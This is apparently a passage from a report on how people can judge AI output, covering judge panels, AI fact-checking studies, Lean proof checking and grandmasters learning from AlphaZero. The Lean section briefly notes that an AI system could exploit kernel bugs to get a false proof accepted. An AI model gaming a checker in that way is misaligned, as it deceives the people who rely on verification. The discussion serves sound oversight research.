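The developer can work out an AI system's accuracy from the ruled-out options alone. Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70% of the time. It never chooses the ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and there is a one in three chance that the specialist ruled out that one. The system therefore chooses the ruled-out option on 10% of questions and avoids it on 90%. The general formula is

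accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

where *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out one. Here it gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, as it should.

A ruled-out option contains less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. In this example, the developer needs about 386 ruled-out options to measure accuracy as precisely as with 100 correct answers. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, the developer needs about 7,100.

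Yin and colleagues tested the method by generating the specialists' replies from answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and with four options the formula triples any resulting error in *q*. The method also measures a system's average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong, except when the system chooses an option that a specialist ruled out.

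With this division of labour, each judge can know about fewer topics but must know them just as well. A newcomer might learn to recognise one disease faster than they could learn a whole branch of medicine, but nobody has tested whether people with such narrow training could rule out answers reliably.

### Panels of judges

Developers can also ask several people and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

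10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right. The table compares this panel with some others.

| Five judges | Each judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 65% | 76% |
| Independent mistakes | 40% | 32% |
| All fooled by the same 30% of questions, independent on the rest | 65% | 70% |
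| Identical mistakes | 65% | 65% |

When the judges all get the same questions wrong, most of the gain disappears. In the third row, even 1,000 judges would be right only 70% of the time.

Real panels are well below the accuracy expected of independent judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and the sentences equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

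In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate. Majority voting in groups of about three didn't clearly improve accuracy, which was 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion didn't help either, as accuracy was 63% before people talked and 62% afterwards. With only 72 groups, though, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from voting.

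Assistance can make panels less useful by giving everyone the same errors. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves little, but if such a critique were wrong, the panel's agreement would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

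### Knowing when to trust the assistant

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make a strong case for combining people with AI, arguing that their different strengths let each cover for some of the other's mistakes. Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, far more than the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it reported the least confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of human raters. When people judged those 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

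In this arrangement, the AI's confidence score determined when to trust it, so nobody had to make that judgment. The researchers still needed reference verdicts to check that the score was reliable and to choose a threshold. A developer would have to repeat that check for new models and new kinds of work, and would need specialists to do it in law or medicine.

Jain and colleagues also tested several ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly improved accuracy was showing raters the web pages and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. A short debate between two AI fact-checkers didn't help either.

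Judging when to trust an assistant is therefore a skill, and people seem to have little of it without training. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The skill may be teachable, since Jain and colleagues cite evidence that such teams do better after training on the strengths and weaknesses of the human and the AI. Evaluators need less of this skill when the assistant supplies evidence instead of verdicts, but they must be able to understand the evidence, and far fewer people can interpret a court ruling than can compare a sentence with a web page, which most people can do.

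The DeepMind experiments also provide some of the most direct evidence on how quickly people improve at judging AI output. Raters from the same pool took part in several rounds, and the average accuracy of unassisted individuals rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. In the earlier rounds, each person could work at most about seven hours. The gain is large for so little practice, though some of it may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

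Practice may also explain part of the benefit that Jain and colleagues attribute to assistance. Combining the AI with people who saw its evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but some of those people had taken part in earlier rounds. In the last round, combining the AI with unassisted raters gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer clearly affected the raters' accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who trains raters should therefore keep testing whether the assistant helps them.

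## Can anyone learn to judge work beyond the best experts?

Lessons, scoring guides and reference verdicts usually come from people who already know what good work looks like. When an AI system does something no specialist could have done, nobody may be able to supply them, and specialists' expectations can mislead. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the power was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that it is exactly 9/4. A trainee who had learned to agree with those colleagues would have rejected the right answer.

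Some work of this kind is still easy to judge, because people can check it without relying on an expert's opinion.

### Results that almost check themselves

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone, so no two points end up in the same place. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. It sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

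- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be undone. Anyone who remembers how to work with fractions can confirm this in a few minutes. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes some university calculus or a few seconds with algebra software.

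In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample an "extremely quick verification" but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant could have contained 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them cancel, although a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz dated their independent computer check the same day as the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

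A newcomer needs almost no training to judge this result, although mathematicians had failed to find it for decades. She has to trust the description of the conjecture she has been given, but mathematicians had long agreed on what the conjecture means.

### What a proof checker does

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single example can prove them. One such theorem is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved with AI in November 2026. It implies that a quantity called the permanent, calculated from a square table of numbers, becomes impractical to compute with additions and multiplications as the table grows. Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with versions in Lean, which certify them more strictly than a mathematics journal normally would.

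Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel would catch the gap in the earlier argument about multiples of 3, and the person who runs it doesn't have to understand the proof.

Software such as Lean can check proofs that nobody could read in full. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 200 days. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to explain the proof's ideas for themselves.

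The kernel can have bugs, and some past bugs allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. AI models are good at finding such bugs, so an AI system could in principle exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In response, Lean's developers now supply four additional kernels so that people can recheck a proof with several programs (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these kernels under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and proved that the kernel's checking method is consistent.

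In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says people used this kernel to check the Riemann proof. He also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unprompted. When the proof appeared, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, though several without one had.

Running the check can still require a powerful computer. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

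### Reading the statement

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its authors meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any "natural number". In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

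Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the Lean version also required *n* to be a multiple of 4, the kernel would accept a proof based on an argument that Fermat found in the 17th century. An evaluator who looked only at the kernel's result might think she had checked the full theorem.

Similar mistakes occur in practice. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) examined Lean versions of textbook theorems and found that some covered only part of the original or added conditions that weakened it. One covered only the cases from 1 to 7 instead of every whole number. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists other traps, such as Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. Sometimes the error is already in the published source, so a person who knows Lean but not the mathematics would miss it.

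AI judges haven't always been reliable at checking translations of mathematics into Lean, though newer models may do better. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an automated judge approved about 97% of the Lean statements that one AI translator produced from ordinary mathematical language, while people approved only 60% to 70%.

A Lean file can also prove something true but less important than the main result of the paper it accompanies. According to Xena, of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper.

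### How long it takes to learn to read Lean

The best evidence on learning time comes from personal accounts. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a course in Lean with little programming experience. He missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. Still, about ten hours of teaching enabled him to later check with confidence that AI had correctly translated his research papers into Lean. One of his collaborators, who had no experience of Lean, became fluent in a few weeks.

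Ten hours is very little compared with the years it takes to become a research mathematician, but Taylor was already a mathematician, and he was checking theorems he had helped to prove. Nobody planted errors in the translations to see whether he would catch them, so his confidence is weak evidence of how many he would catch.

No study has measured how long a person without mathematical training would need to learn to read the statement of a theorem. They would have to learn the concepts in the statement, but not those used only in the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses school arithmetic, so a few days might be enough to learn to read it and avoid the common traps. The Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, would probably require years of study. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version of its statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's trusted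 mathematical library.

Even then, the statement can be much shorter than the proof. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. At 30 seconds a line, an expert could read those in about 47 hours. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions.

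Experts can do this reading once for everyone else. If they agree on a Lean statement before an AI system tries to prove it, a newcomer only has to run a tool that checks whether the AI's proof proves that statement. She relies on expertise that someone else has already used, as an exam marker does with a good scoring guide. But the experts don't have to foresee how the proof will work, whereas the writers of a scoring guide have to anticipate the answers.

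### Results that still need specialists

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

A newcomer might understand a sign error once someone pointed it out, since it can be as simple as a minus that should be a plus. But to find the error herself, she would have to follow the algebra well enough to know which sign belonged there. The three withdrawals are also weak evidence about the overall error rate, since nobody could have carefully read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

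About 55% of the manuscripts, or roughly 400, had no Lean code. If each took a specialist a 40-hour week to check, one person would need about eight years to check them all. Specialists can miss errors too. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that in 2019 he blogged about an attempted proof of one of his own conjectures. That proof turned out to be wrong, but AI has since proved the conjecture.

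Experts can also verify a result they didn't think of. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They say that AI generated the main ideas and that they carefully verified the work, then simplified it. Their account, which Aaronson quotes, suggests that specialists can sometimes judge work beyond what their field had produced. But it offers little hope of a shortcut for newcomers, because the three already had the training to follow the argument.

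A mathematical result can leave this category if it is translated into a formal language such as Lean, whose kernel can check the proof while people concentrate on the statement. Taylor and a collaborator used AI to translate two of their joint papers into Lean within a month in early 2026, and Taylor says the process has since become much easier. A legal memo is much harder to convert because most legal arguments have no agreed formal language.

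### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People might also learn to judge superhuman work by studying with the system that produced it. Board games provide the best evidence, because programs have been stronger than any person for years. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

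The researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred move sequences with worse ones and looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the two. They kept patterns that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI program learn to choose better moves. They selected chess positions to illustrate each pattern, without trying to describe it in words. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to prepare an attack on the other side of the board.

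The grandmasters first tried some of these positions as puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These gains are uncertain because there were so few puzzles. If the three stages were equally long, each had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so a gain of 6 points could mean just one more correct answer. The study compared players only with their own earlier results, so easier puzzles or practice could also explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters could learn from a few examples partly because they already knew so much about chess, whereas a beginner who saw the queen move back might not understand why it mattered.

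### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had longer to learn from superhuman programs. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in one game it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. The following year it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Before AlphaGo, an evaluator who had learned perfectly from the best human players would also have learned some of their mistakes.

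The average quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on similar technology appeared in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and that the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Another study found that players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while other players did. This makes it more likely that the program caused the gain.

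Players may have copied some of the program's moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017. Copying improves a player's decisions in familiar positions, but it may not help them judge new ones.

The players also remained far below the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives ratings of at most 3,900 for humans and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Under the standard formula for these ratings, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

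1 / (1 + 10^(1,285/400)) ≈ 0.0006

where 1,285 is the gap between the ratings. The best human would therefore expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Chess and Go players can use the program itself as a reliable standard, which most people judging AI output lack. It evaluates any move within seconds, and its results against other players show that its evaluations are good. Players therefore get the quick, accurate feedback that skilled judgement depends on. Even a spectator who knows little more than the rules can use a chess program, with almost no training, to see that a grandmaster has blundered, which she probably couldn't tell without it.

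### Advice that nobody can check in time

Long-range policy advice has no equivalent of a chess program or the Lean kernel. Suppose an AI system advises a government to build nuclear power stations instead of wind farms because it expects this to make electricity cheaper in 2056. The government would have to wait 30 years to learn the price, and would never learn what it would have been with wind farms.

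Evaluators could check the arithmetic and the sources, and test the system on forecasts that come due within a few months. But success over three months may not carry over to 30 years, and Tetlock's experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers. A panel of economists could review the advice, but if the system were better at energy policy than they were, their disagreement wouldn't show that the advice was wrong.

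The time it takes to become a competent judge of work beyond the best experts depends mostly on whether the work can be checked without relying on the judge's own understanding of it. With such a check, a person may need only minutes to confirm a counterexample, or perhaps ten hours to learn to read a formal statement about mathematics she already knows. Without one, training could make evaluators more confident and consistent, but nobody could measure whether it had made them more accurate.
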